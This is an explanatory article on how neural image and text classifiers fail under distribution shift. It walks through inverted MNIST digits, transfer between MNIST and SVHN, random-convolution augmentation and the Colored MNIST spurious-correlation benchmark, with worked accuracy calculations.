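# Failures of neural classifiers under distribution shift: recoloured digits and negated sentences

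## What does a high test score show, and when does it stop holding?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. For example, it might label a small image with a digit from 0 to 9, or a sentence from a film review as "positive" or "negative". A neural classifier does this with a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic whose numerical settings, called weights, are learned from labelled examples. Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy, the share of right answers on examples not used in training. A classifier with accuracy close to 100% can still fail on inputs that people read easily, such as a digit in an unusual colour or a sentence with "not" in it. These failures come from distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data on which people test or use it.

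### Training, testing and the assumption that joins them

Training starts from n examples, each an input x with its right label y. A loss function puts a number on how wrong the model's answer f(x) is, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the weights to make the average loss as small as it can:

(1/n) Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Ordinary training, technically called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), rewards right answers regardless of how the model reaches them. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) points out that infinitely many functions fit a fixed training set perfectly, and that developers have only limited control over which one the algorithm finds. Two such functions can disagree on almost every image of some other kind, even though they agree on every training image.

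A low training loss is little evidence that a network will do well on new inputs, since a large network can memorise its training examples. Developers therefore hold some examples back as a test set. Using the test score to predict performance on future inputs requires assuming that the training examples, test examples and future inputs are all independent draws from one probability distribution, or "i.i.d." (independent and identically distributed). Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, describe this as the implicit assumption under which deep learning had its successes in vision and language. An in-domain test uses held-out examples from the same source as the training data. An out-of-domain test uses examples of the same task from another source, or examples that someone has changed in a stated way.

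### What the margin of error covers

Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2017), in *On the Limitation of Convolutional Neural Networks in Recognizing Negative Images*, trained LeNet-5, a small image network from the 1990s, on the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset. It labelled 99.21% of the 10,000 test images correctly, which leaves 79 errors. How far could luck in the choice of those 10,000 images have moved the figure? For an error rate ν on n independent examples, the usual 95% margin is

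1.96 × √(ν(1 − ν)/n) = 1.96 × √(0.0079 × 0.9921/10,000) ≈ 0.0017

or 0.17 percentage points. The accuracy on an endless supply of similar digits thus plausibly lies between 99.04% and 99.38%.

The margin of error on a test score works like the one in an opinion poll. A poll of 10,000 French voters has a small margin of error for French voters, but that margin doesn't apply to Portuguese voters. Similarly, the formula accounts for the number of images but not where they came from. When Hosseini and colleagues inverted the test digits, replacing each pixel value x between 0 and 1 with 1 − x, the same network's score fell to 34.65%, a drop more than 300 times the margin.

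The margin is a little optimistic even for new images from the same source. It holds for a single use of the test set, as Yadav and Bottou (2019) note in *Cold Case*, but researchers have used MNIST's test set for decades. It also assumes that the examples are independent, but about half of the test digits were written by only 48 people. MNIST's makers originally prepared 60,000 test digits and released 10,000. To check how much the reuse matters, Yadav and Bottou reconstructed the missing 50,000 and tried a version of LeNet-5 on them. Its error rate was 0.82% on the official test set and 1.08% on the reconstructed digits. Other models also did slightly worse on the reconstructed digits, but their ranking hardly changed. The difference of about a quarter of a point is real but tiny next to the fall on inverted digits, and Yadav and Bottou conclude that a shift in the data is far more dangerous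 than an overused test set.

### The datasets

MNIST consists of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images, each a grey-scale digit of 28 by 28 pixels. How these sets were made affects what a score of 99% means. The digits come from NIST, the American standards institute, which had originally used digits written by Census Bureau employees for training and digits written by high-school students for testing. The employees wrote far more neatly. LeCun, Cortes and Burges explain in *The MNIST Database* that they mixed the two groups because conclusions about learning methods should not depend on which part of the data is used for training. They put equal numbers of employees' and students' digits into each set, and kept any one writer's digits from appearing in both.

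NIST had supplied what would now be called an out-of-domain test, and MNIST's makers turned it into an in-domain one. This was sensible for comparing learning methods, but it made the test easier by design, since classifiers were now trained on thousands of digits written by students, whose digits make up the harder half of the test. The test still measures how well a classifier reads digits by new writers from the same two populations. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, object that shuffling destroys the information about how the data change from one source to another, and remark that it "is something that we do, not something that Nature does for us". The best models now get all but a few odd test digits right, according to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), and researchers widely consider the dataset too easy.

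Street View House Numbers (SVHN) has the same ten labels but very different pictures. In *Reading Digits in Natural Images with Unsupervised Feature Learning*, Netzer, Wang and colleagues (2011) cropped over 600,000 digits from Google's street photographs. The standard version has 73,257 training digits and 26,032 test digits. They are colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, with varied fonts, blur and uneven light. Netzer and colleagues estimated human accuracy at 98.0% by trying the task themselves.

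SVHN also shows that the same-distribution assumption can fail unnoticed for years in a standard benchmark. *The SVHN Dataset Is Deceptive for Probabilistic Generative Models* (Xiao, Zenn and Bamler, 2023) compared random batches of its images using a common measure of dissimilarity. The distance between two training batches was 3.3, while the distance between a training batch and a test batch was 16.7. Yet classifiers performed about equally well on the official split and on a properly shuffled one, apparently because the official test set has a higher proportion of the easier kinds of image found in the training set. Whether a shift hurts performance therefore depends on where the new inputs fall.

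For language, a common starting point is sentiment. In *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*, Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013) split 11,855 sentences from film reviews into phrases and had people rate every phrase from very negative to very positive. SST-2 is the version of this dataset with two labels, positive and negative. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) include it in *GLUE*, a collection of nine language tasks, and list 67,000 training and 1,800 test examples. Most of the training examples must be phrases, because the dataset has fewer than 12,000 sentences.

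The other two language datasets concern natural language inference (NLI), in which a classifier gets two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced SNLI, a dataset of 570,152 pairs. Its premises are photo captions. Paid workers saw each caption without the photo and wrote one sentence that was definitely true of the scene (entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one that was definitely false (contradiction). For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as an entailment and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as a contradiction. Because workers wrote each hypothesis to fit a given label, their habits in producing contradictions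 can leave traces in the wording.

*A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduces MNLI, which repeats the method with 433,000 pairs and premises from ten genres, including fiction, telephone calls and travel guides. Only five genres appear in the training set. The test set has a "matched" part from those five and an out-of-domain "mismatched" part from the other five. Knowing that a test is out-of-domain gives little idea of how far accuracy will fall. A strong model of the time scored 72.3% on the matched part and 72.1% on the mismatched part. But after training on MNLI, the same model design scored only 60.7% on SNLI, compared with 86.7% after training on SNLI itself.

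People don't encounter premises and hypotheses in pairs outside research, so Wang and colleagues call NLI a task with no natural input distribution. We can check whether the photographs in a house-number test set resemble real streets, but an NLI score always measures performance on a mixture of sentences that the dataset's makers chose.

### Covariate shift and correlation shift

Write X for the input and Y for its right label. P(X) describes how often each input occurs, and P(Y|X) how likely each label is for a given input. Under covariate shift the first changes and the second stays put:

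P_train(X) ≠ P_test(X), while P_train(Y|X) = P_test(Y|X)

The inputs can change while the correct label for each input stays the same, as when a classifier trained on MNIST is given photographs of house numbers. A photographed brass 7 looks unlike anything in MNIST, but it is still a 7. Similarly, a sentiment classifier might be trained on reviews that seldom contain a negation and tested on sentences that all contain one. "The film was never dull" has the same correct label in both sets, but sentences like it are rare in training and common in the test. Training constrains the function only near the training examples. Far from them, functions that fit the training data equally well can give quite different answers.

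Correlation shift concerns some feature Z of the input, such as the colour of a digit or the presence of the word "not". What changes is the link between that feature and the label:

P_train(Y|Z) ≠ P_test(Y|Z)

The standard digit example is Colored MNIST, where digits are red or green and the colour that usually goes with a label in training usually goes with the other label in testing. For a sentence example with invented numbers, suppose an NLI classifier must decide whether a hypothesis contradicts its premise, and 20% of hypotheses contain "not" in both training and testing. In training, 80% of the hypotheses with "not" are contradictions, compared with 30% of those without it. In testing, 40% are contradictions with or without the word. A classifier that answers "contradiction" exactly when the hypothesis contains "not" scores 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 72% on the training data and 0.2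 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 56% on the test data. Always answering "no contradiction" would score 60% on both. The classifier is therefore 12 points better than that baseline in training and 4 points worse in testing, even though every test sentence may look ordinary.

Ye and colleagues turn this into a measurement. With p for the training distribution and q for the test distribution, they define the amount of correlation shift as

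½ ∫ √(p(z)q(z)) Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz

over the feature values z that occur in both. The result lies between 0 and 1, and the square root keeps rare features from dominating it. In the invented example it comes to ½ × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.16. Feature values that occur in only one of the two distributions go into a separate quantity, diversity shift, which is 0 here because hypotheses with and without "not" occur on both sides. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) treats diversity shift as a generalisation of covariate shift.

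The two definitions overlap. If the full image determines which digit it shows, swapping the colours makes red 3s rarer and green 3s more common but does not change P(Y|X), so it is strictly covariate shift as well. It is more useful to distinguish two causes of failure. The input may be unlike anything in the classifier's training data, or the classifier may rely on a familiar feature that no longer predicts the label.

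### Spurious features and shortcuts

A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data but is irrelevant to the task, and it may not predict the label elsewhere. A shortcut is a decision rule that uses such a feature and works in-domain. Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate both with cows and camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a network can reach a low training error by classifying the background, but it then misclassifies a cow on a beach.

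Average accuracy can hide a classifier's use of a shortcut. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the subject, groups examples by their combination of label and spurious attribute. If we group the invented NLI data this way, the "not" rule gets every contradiction with "not" right and every non-contradiction with "not" wrong. Its worst-group accuracy (its accuracy on the group where it does worst) is therefore 0% even on the training data, where its average is 72%.

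In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it is not causal, because it arose by chance or through a third variable. That definition fits machine learning badly, because a non-causal correlation can still be useful for prediction. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and moonlight. Neither causes the other, but the phase of the moon drives both, so the brightness of the night is a decent predictor of the tide. They found very few machine-learning papers that used a causal definition. Researchers instead asked whether a correlation was relevant to the task, whether it would carry over to new data, whether a person would use it, or whether it could do social harm. These criteria can conflict, but they all depend on what someone wants the classifier to do. For example, colour is spurious in a set of red and green digits if the designer wants to know the number, but not if the designer wants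 to sort them by colour.

Negation is harder to handle than colour because a sentence classifier needs the word "not" to read a sentence correctly, while a digit classifier can safely ignore colour. The spurious feature is the presence of the word, regardless of what it negates. Using context is not always a fault, either. *Spawrious* (2023), a set of test images for this problem, acknowledges that people also rely on context, and counts a spurious feature as harmful when it can trigger a label without the object in the picture.

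We can rarely tell from a training set which of its correlations will last, but it can help if the data is separated into environments, which are portions collected under different conditions. In an example from Arjovsky and colleagues, 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on grass and 90% in another's, while the shape of a cow is the same in both. Ordinary training pools the two sets and minimises the average error, so it doesn't use the difference between 80% and 90%.

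## What happens when digits are recoloured or photographed in the street?

Every digit in MNIST is white on a black background, so colour is unrelated to the label and a network cannot use it as a shortcut. But nothing in the training teaches the network to treat a black digit on white like a white digit on black, and accuracy falls a long way when the appearance of the digits changes.

### Inverted images

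Inverting an image swaps light and dark but leaves every outline in place. LeNet-5 classified 34.65% of inverted digits correctly, well above the 10% or so expected from guessing, so it still recognised some of them. It answered 4 and 6 far too often. Hosseini and colleagues also found that their networks tended to get worse on inverted images as training went on, while accuracy on ordinary test images held up.

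Hosseini and colleagues next tried data augmentation, the common practice of adding altered copies of the training images so that a network learns to ignore the alterations. With shifted and mirrored copies, accuracy on ordinary digits hardly changed, at 99.25%, but accuracy on inverted digits fell to 12.38%. Repeat runs gave similar results. This surprised them, and they concluded that the network had fitted the training distribution more closely. The added copies were also white on black, so they added plenty of information about position without adding any about colour.

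The fall was even larger for traffic signs. A network trained on a German dataset with 43 kinds of sign scored 98.54% on ordinary test photographs and 12.66% on inverted ones. Random answers would score 3.76%. A network trained and tested on greyscale versions fell from 98.12% to 12.29%, so the loss of the familiar reds and blues can't be the main cause. Hosseini and colleagues also gave the task to ten people, who had an example of each sign to refer to and didn't know that some pictures were inverted. Their accuracy fell only from 98.48% to 97.31% in colour, and from 98.00% to 96.41% in greyscale.

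Ten people is a small sample, but a larger one would be unlikely to close the gap between their loss of 1 point and the network's loss of 86. The reason for the human advantage is less clear. Hosseini and colleagues think people notice that the colours are useless and switch to the most informative feature left, usually the outline. Only one sign in the set is an octagon, so an octagon of any colour must be that sign. A network, by contrast, passes every image through the same fixed filters. The people had also spent their lives seeing shapes in many colours, while the network had learned from fewer than 40,000 photographs of signs.

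Variety in the training images seems to help. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs of animals and vehicles, the accuracy of the deepest of five networks fell from 84.01% to 47.88%, a much smaller drop than on digits or signs. Hosseini and colleagues attribute this to the range of colours within each class. Birds come in many colours, whereas photographs of a given traffic sign look much alike. The datasets also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

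### What inversion does to the evidence in an image

The effect is easiest to work out for a linear classifier, which has one weight for each pixel and each digit. Its score for digit k is

s_k(x) = w_k·x + b_k

Here w_k·x means multiplying every pixel value by its weight and adding up the results, and b_k is a constant. The classifier answers with the highest-scoring digit. A positive weight means that ink at that pixel counts in favour of the digit, and a negative weight means that it counts against. For the inverted image the score becomes

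s_k(1 − x) = w_k·(1 − x) + b_k = sum(w_k) + b_k − w_k·x

The terms sum(w_k) and b_k are the same for every image. Only w_k·x depends on the image, and it now has a minus sign, so each pixel's contribution to the score is reversed.

Suppose a classifier tells 1s from 0s using just two pixels. The first, in the middle of the image where a 1 has ink, has weight +1. The second, on the ring where a 0 has ink, has weight −1. The constant is 0, and a positive total means "1". A typical 1 has pixel values (1, 0) and scores +1. When the image is inverted, its pixel values are (0, 1) and it scores −1, the same as an ordinary 0.

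Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Shape Bias Property of Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested a linear classifier on inverted MNIST digits, and it got 0% right. Guessing, or giving the same answer every time, would score about 10%. The formula explains this result, because on inverted images the classifier tends to pick the digit with the largest constant term, except on images that resemble that digit, where the subtracted evidence is largest.

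More training data can't rescue a linear classifier. Let m be the lead of digit i over digit j on some ordinary image. On the inverted image the lead is c − m, where

c = sum(w_i) − sum(w_j) + 2(b_i − b_j)

The classifier can get an image of an i right both ordinary and inverted only if m is between 0 and c, so c must be positive. For an image of a j, c must be negative. Both can't be true, so at most one of the ten digits can ever be right in both versions. With equal numbers of each digit, accuracy on a half-inverted set therefore cannot exceed 55%. A linear classifier that Hosseini and colleagues trained on ordinary and inverted digits together scored far lower, about 15% even on the training images.

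The derivation only approximates what happens in a deep network, which also computes weighted sums but typically sets negative results to zero before passing them to the next layer. Inversion changes which units in the first layer are active, so the next layer receives an unfamiliar combination of signals rather than the old ones with their signs flipped. As a result, the final scores aren't simply reversed.

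Convolutional networks such as LeNet-5 also apply small filters across the whole image, and many of these filters respond to edges. A white stroke on black has a dark-to-light edge on one side and a light-to-dark edge on the other. Inverting the colours swaps these two edges, so some information about shape survives. The 2018 measurements fit this account. On inverted digits, the linear classifier scored 0%, networks without convolutions scored about 8%, and a convolutional network scored 12.2% or 28.3%, depending on one design choice.

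Inversion also brightens the background, which makes up most of an MNIST image. An independent replication of the experiment in 2017 helps separate this effect from the reversal of the strokes, because it tested a network on −x as well as 1 − x. In −x, the background stays at zero and only the strokes change sign. The network scored 47.64% on 1 − x but only 13.49% on −x, so reversing the strokes is enough to make it fail, even without a bright background.

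### How far the result depends on the set-up

The network in that replication scored 47.64% on inverted digits, compared with 34.65% for LeNet-5 and 6.58% in an early version of the original experiment, whose network the replication was meant to copy. The early description left a few details open, such as the training algorithm, and these evidently affect the result. All three networks scored about 99% on ordinary digits. A drop of at least 50 points is therefore a robust finding, though the exact accuracy on inverted digits varies between experiments.

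In the 2018 experiments, accuracy on inverted images depended partly on batch normalisation, which rescales the inputs to each layer so that their average and spread stay the same from one batch of images to the next. It raised the convolutional network's accuracy on inverted digits from 12.2% to 28.3%, and on inverted CIFAR-10 photographs from 21.4% to 38.7%.

The training data made a much larger difference. Hosseini and colleagues trained the same convolutional design in three ways, and all three networks scored 99.5% on ordinary test digits but behaved very differently on inverted ones. The network trained only on ordinary images scored 28.3% on inverted digits, and the one trained on both kinds scored 99.5%. For the third, they deliberately mislabelled the inverted training images, calling an inverted 3 a 4, an inverted 4 a 5 and so on. It gave these shifted labels to 99.5% of inverted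 test digits and the true label to 0%.

A further experiment tested whether a network could learn from some digits that colour is irrelevant and apply the lesson to others. The network was trained on all the ordinary digits plus inverted images of nine of the ten, then tested on inverted images of the tenth. It scored 97.7% with batch normalisation and 0% without it. A plausible explanation for the 0% score is that no inverted training image shows the tenth digit, so in the training set a bright background is perfect evidence against that digit.

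Training on inverted letters can also help a network classify inverted digits. notMNIST is a dataset of the letters A to J in many fonts. A network trained on ordinary digits together with ordinary and inverted notMNIST letters scored 99.8% on inverted digits, although it had never trained on one. But with only 10 to 100 inverted letters in the training set, accuracy on inverted digits fell to 0%, perhaps because the letters had their own labels and the network had learned to associate a bright background with letters.

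The weights a network started with also affected its accuracy after training. A network trained first on ordinary and inverted letters, then only on ordinary digits, scored 95.4% on inverted digits, compared with 29.1% for a network that started from random weights. Replacing the letters with images of random noise and their inverses left accuracy at about 30%. The convolutional design can therefore represent a rule that works in both colour schemes, but ordinary training on MNIST alone does not produce it.

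### Digits over photographs and on houses

Inversion is an artificial and very regular change, whereas the changes in MNIST-M vary from image to image. Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, made MNIST-M by blending MNIST digits with random patches of colour photographs. The handwriting is the same, but the strokes and background vary in colour and texture, and the strokes are no longer always lighter than the background. According to *Associative Domain Adaptation* (2017), people can easily identify the digits, but the task is significantly harder for a machine than MNIST.

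Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions*, compared several such changes. They trained a small convolutional network on 10,000 MNIST images and tested it on MNIST-M, the house numbers of SVHN, the handwritten digits from postal envelopes in USPS, and the computer-generated digits in SYNTH, which were designed to resemble SVHN. They also tried several remedies, none of which used images from the new sets for training. The results are percentages of right answers, and the last column gives the average over the four new sets.

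| Training | MNIST | MNIST-M | SVHN | USPS | SYNTH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.40 | 58.87 | 33.41 | 79.27 | 42.43 | 53.50 |
| All images in greyscale | 98.82 | 58.41 | 36.06 | 80.45 | 45.00 | 54.98 |
| Colour jitter | 98.72 | 62.72 | 39.61 | 79.18 | 46.40 | 56.98 |
| Edge-like filter (BandPass) | 98.65 | 70.22 | 48.34 | 78.60 | 57.17 | 63.58 |
| Standard augmentations (MultiAug) | 98.80 | 62.32 | 39.07 | 79.31 | 46.48 | 56.79 |
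| Penalty on local features (PAR) | 98.79 | 61.16 | 36.08 | 79.95 | 45.48 | 55.67 |
| Adversarial images (GUD) | – | 60.41 | 35.51 | 77.26 | 45.32 | 54.62 |
| Adversarial images (M-ADA) | – | 67.94 | 42.55 | 78.53 | 48.95 | 59.49 |
| Random convolutions | 98.86 | 87.67 | 54.95 | 82.08 | 63.37 | 72.02 |
| Random convolutions, blended with the original | 98.85 | 87.76 | 57.52 | 83.36 | 62.88 | 72.88 |
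| The same with standard augmentations | 98.82 | 87.89 | 62.07 | 84.39 | 63.90 | 74.56 |

With ordinary training, accuracy falls by 40 points on MNIST-M and by 65 on SVHN. It also falls by 19 points on USPS, which contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, like MNIST. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) notes that USPS images have a lower resolution, at 16 by 16 pixels, and differ in slant, stroke thickness and shape.

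Colour, as distinct from brightness, explains very little of the loss on SVHN. Converting all training and test images to greyscale raised accuracy only from 33.41% to 36.06%. Accuracy on SVHN had a standard deviation of 5.28 points across five runs of ordinary training, so this gain could be due to chance. On MNIST-M, greyscale made no real difference. A greyscale photograph of a house number can still show a dark digit on a pale, mottled wall, which is very different from an MNIST image.

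The filter labelled BandPass was more useful, raising accuracy on SVHN to 48.34%. It responds to edges and fine detail and discards uniform brightness, which suggests that much of the problem comes from the brightness of strokes relative to their background.

### Random convolutions

The most successful method in the table supports this reading. A convolution slides a small grid of weights over an image and replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of the pixels around it. Networks normally learn these weights. Xu and colleagues instead drew fresh random weights again and again during training, and used the filtered images as extra training images with the original labels. The steps are as follows:

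1. Choose a grid size at random: 1, 3, 5 or 7 pixels across.
2. Fill the grid with random weights and apply it to the training image.
3. In the blended version, mix the result with the original image in random proportions.
4. Make three such variants of each image, and add a penalty to the loss if the network's answers to them differ.

A random filter scrambles colours and fine texture. Shapes larger than the filter mostly survive, because neighbouring pixels that looked alike before filtering usually look alike afterwards. The network therefore trains on the same handwriting in thousands of different colours and textures.

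The smallest grid, a single pixel, is the most informative because it can only recolour an image. MNIST digits are grey, so their red, green and blue values are equal. A one-pixel random convolution multiplies this shared value by a different random number in each colour channel. These numbers are as likely to be negative as positive, so in each channel the digit is darker than its background about half the time. Ordinary colour jitter, which changes brightness, contrast and saturation, never reverses light and dark.

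One-pixel random convolutions worked much better than colour jitter. Colour jitter reached 39.61% on SVHN and 62.72% on MNIST-M, while random convolutions applied to half the training images reached 55.97% and 85.17%. Recolouring only a tenth of the images still gave 53.67% and 83.53%. Recolouring recovered about two-thirds of the lost accuracy on MNIST-M but only about a third on SVHN. These shares are rough because any augmentation can also help a network in more general ways.

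Larger grids and blending added little, bringing accuracy on SVHN to 57.52%. Adding standard augmentations raised it to 62.07%. Random convolutions also raised accuracy from 88.20% to 91.62% on MNIST-C, a set of artificially corrupted MNIST digits. The figures for the four new sets are probably somewhat inflated, because Xu and colleagues used the average score on those same sets to choose settings such as the share of filtered images.

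That still leaves more than half of the original loss on SVHN, and the photographs differ from MNIST in many respects that recolouring can't imitate:

- House numbers are mostly in printed or moulded fonts, whose shapes differ from handwriting.
- A picture often contains parts of neighbouring digits. *Maximizing Information in Domain-Invariant Representation Improves Transfer Learning* (2023) counts these as noise, along with blurry backgrounds.
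- MNIST digits are centred on a clean background, as *Domain-Adaptive Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding for Image Classification* (2026) points out, whereas the size of the digits and the contrast vary from one photograph to another.

The neighbouring digits pose a problem that doesn't exist in MNIST. If a picture shows the 2 of "127" with half a 1 on the left and half a 7 on the right, the correct answer is 2 because it is in the middle. A network trained on single digits has never had to learn to pick the middle one.

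### Results from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use this test, with the same 10,000 MNIST images for training, and accuracy on SVHN has continued to rise. Cho and Chunara (2025), in *Dealing with the Evil Twins*, report 27.83% accuracy for ordinary training and 57.78% for training with randomly chosen transformations of the images. They argue that random transformations could work better, but some conflict, so training on one undoes what the network learned from another.

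The conflict appeared when a network trained on digits rotated 45 degrees clockwise was retrained on digits rotated 45 degrees counterclockwise. Its accuracy on the clockwise digits fell to 25.2%. The proposed remedy compares the network's weights at intervals with an earlier copy, and averages the two for the 80% of weights that have changed most. This raised accuracy to 63.93% on SVHN and 93.42% on USPS.

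Heidari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-Level Optimization for Single Domain Generalization*, made five altered versions of the training set, each with a different kind of change, such as shifted colours, distorted geometry or altered texture. An auxiliary network summarises the style of a batch of images, and the classifier uses the summary to adjust its internal features. Training alternates between teaching the classifier to label the original digits and teaching the auxiliary network to make the classifier work on the altered ones. Accuracy reached 70.1% on SVHN, 85.2% on MNIST-M, 79.8% on the synthetic digits and 96.0% on USPS.

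The 2026 paper gives the same baseline as the 2025 one, 27.8% after rounding, so the two figures appear to be a single measurement. It is a little below Xu and colleagues' 33.41%, but within the range expected from the variation across their five runs. The altered training sets also cover some of the test conditions. One of the five versions involves inversion, so the network has already seen dark digits on a light background. This is legitimate, but it means the higher scores reflect researchers' knowledge of how pictures of digits can vary, as well as what a network can learn from MNIST.

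The gains are uneven. On USPS, 96.0% is close to the 97.66% that a small convolutional network scored after training on USPS itself (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Trust-Aware Joint Feature-Prediction Discrepancy for Robust Domain Adaptation*). On SVHN, the same kind of network scored 94.51% after training on SVHN, 24 points above the best result from MNIST. Heidari and colleagues used LeNet for their digit experiments, so their figures show how much a small network can learn from 10,000 handwritten digits but are weak evidence about the limits of large current models.

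### From street photographs to handwriting

Accuracy fell less when Ding and colleagues trained networks on SVHN and tested them on MNIST. The convolutional network fell from 94.51% on SVHN to 68.65% on MNIST. A small vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and relates them to one another, fell from 93.79% to 70.34%. Both lost about 25 points, compared with 65 for Xu and colleagues' network, which was trained on MNIST and tested on SVHN.

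The effects of covariate shift depend on its direction. The house numbers in SVHN come in many fonts, sizes and colours, both light on dark and dark on light, so a clean white digit on black is unusual among them but within their range. MNIST has no such variety. Ganin and Lempitsky therefore expected the two directions to differ in difficulty, and their networks' internal features supported this. The features of the two kinds of image formed clearly separate groups in a network trained on MNIST, but were much more mixed in one trained on SVHN.

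*Enlarging Discriminative Power by Adding an Extra Class in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) adds that MNIST is the easier set to classify, which gives a network tested on it an advantage. The remaining loss of 25 points is large for such an easy test. Handwriting is probably part of the reason, because a network trained on house numbers sees few handwritten shapes.

The loss of accuracy depends heavily on the set-up. *Generate To Adapt* (2017) reports 60.3% on MNIST for a network trained only on SVHN. In *Learning to Ignore* (2021), a network with 91% accuracy on SVHN scored 11% on MNIST, about the same as guessing, and adding 200 MNIST images to its training set raised this only to 13%. Training on a diverse set of images evidently makes good transfer possible but does not guarantee it.

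The type of network can affect which direction of transfer between the USPS and MNIST digit datasets is easier. Ding and colleagues' convolutional network was more accurate when transferred from USPS to MNIST (94.31%) than from MNIST to USPS (85.70%). Their vision transformer was more accurate from MNIST to USPS (94.02%) than from USPS to MNIST (54.17%).

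## What happens when colour predicts the label in training and misleads in testing?

A network may fail on inverted digits or photographed house numbers because such images look unlike anything in MNIST. Colored MNIST rules out that explanation. Every test image is an ordinary handwritten digit in red or green, the training set contains every digit in both colours, and only the link between colour and label changes between training and testing.

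### How the dataset works

Arjovsky and colleagues turned MNIST into a task with two labels, in three steps:

1. Give the digits 0 to 4 the provisional label 0, and the digits 5 to 9 the provisional label 1.
2. Flip each provisional label with a probability of 25%. The result is the final label, which the network has to predict.
3. Colour the digit to match its final label, red for 1 and green for 0, but use the wrong colour in some cases. The wrong colour appears 20% of the time in one training environment, 10% in the other and 90% in the test environment.

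Step 2 means even a clear 3 has the label 1 in a quarter of cases. Someone who reads every digit correctly can therefore get only 75% of the labels right. The colours depend on the final labels, so, unlike the shapes, they carry information about which labels were flipped.

Compare two simple rules. The shape rule answers 1 for the digits 5 to 9, and the colour rule answers 1 for red. With the two training environments pooled, the shape rule is right 75% of the time and the colour rule 85%. Their errors are independent, so we can multiply the probabilities:

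| | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Both rules right | 0.75 × 0.85 = 63.75% | 0.75 × 0.10 = 7.5% |
| Only the shape rule right | 0.75 × 0.15 = 11.25% | 0.75 × 0.90 = 67.5% |
| Only the colour rule right | 0.25 × 0.85 = 21.25% | 0.25 × 0.10 = 2.5% |
| Both rules wrong | 0.25 × 0.15 = 3.75% | 0.25 × 0.90 = 22.5% |

The colour and shape rules conflict on 32.5% of the training images, and the colour rule is right on about 65% of those (0.2125/0.325). The best policy in training is therefore to always follow colour, which gives 85% accuracy in training but 10% in the test. Shape is useful only for judging confidence, since a training answer is 94% likely to be right when the two rules agree.

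When colour and digit shape point to different labels, the colour rule is right 57% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other, so colour would win even without pooling them. In the test environment it is right less than 4% of the time. These figures follow from a formula in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020). They mean that the most likely label for the same image changes between training and test, so Colored MNIST is not a case of covariate shift, even under the strict definition. On Ye and colleagues' scale from 0 to 1, its correlation shift is about 0.75 and its diversity shift is 0.

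### What the networks learned

Arjovsky and colleagues trained a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain network without convolutions, and averaged the results over ten runs. The table compares the networks to the two rules.

| | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Colour rule | 85 | 10 |
| Ordinary training | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| Shape rule | 75 | 75 |
| Ordinary training on greyscale images | 73.5 | 73.0 |

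The greyscale network received the same digits and noisy labels, but no colour. A network that sorts a share q of the digits correctly into low and high matches the noisy labels in 0.75q + 0.25(1 − q) of cases, so a test score of 73.0% implies that q is about 96%. The training images therefore contained enough information for a plain network to learn the digits' shapes despite the label noise, but the network trained on coloured images made little use of that information.

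That network could exceed the best policy's 85% because its 87.4% was measured on the training images, and a network can memorise individual images along with their labels. The extra 2.4 points correspond to about 1,200 of the 50,000 training images. Luck in the colouring can't account for the gap, because with that many images it would move the colour rule's score by only about 0.3 points either way. The greyscale network shows little sign of memorisation, with only half a point between its two scores, and it isn't clear why the two networks differ in this.

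Memorisation doesn't help on held-out images, so a classifier should score no higher than the ceiling on an in-domain test. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021) report an experiment that fits this prediction in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*. They used only 0s and 1s, with a colour that matched the label 90% of the time and a shape that matched it 75% of the time. A classifier trained in the ordinary way scored 90% on held-out images from the training distribution and 10% after they reversed the colours, exactly as the colour rule would.

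Memorised exceptions may also explain why Arjovsky and colleagues' network scored 17.1% in the test rather than 10%. The shape rule gives the right label for three-quarters of the training images with a misleading colour, so a network that memorises these images is likely to learn something about shape as well. We would expect a score of 17.1% if the network followed shape in about 11% of the test images where shape and colour indicate different labels.

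### Was the network right to follow colour?

One can object that it was reasonable for the network to rely on colour, because colour was the better predictor in the pooled training data. A statistician who had the same data but didn't know what the pictures meant would choose colour too. Also, 85% is a poor score on an easy digit task, so developers would suspect a problem. The puzzling failures are those of classifiers with nearly perfect scores.

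I think this criticism of the original dataset is mostly right. Arjovsky and colleagues deliberately made colour the stronger signal in training, so that any method that only minimises training error would tend to use it. Colored MNIST shows that such a method can do far worse than guessing when a correlation reverses. It can't show that networks prefer colour to a better feature, because the training data contained no better feature.

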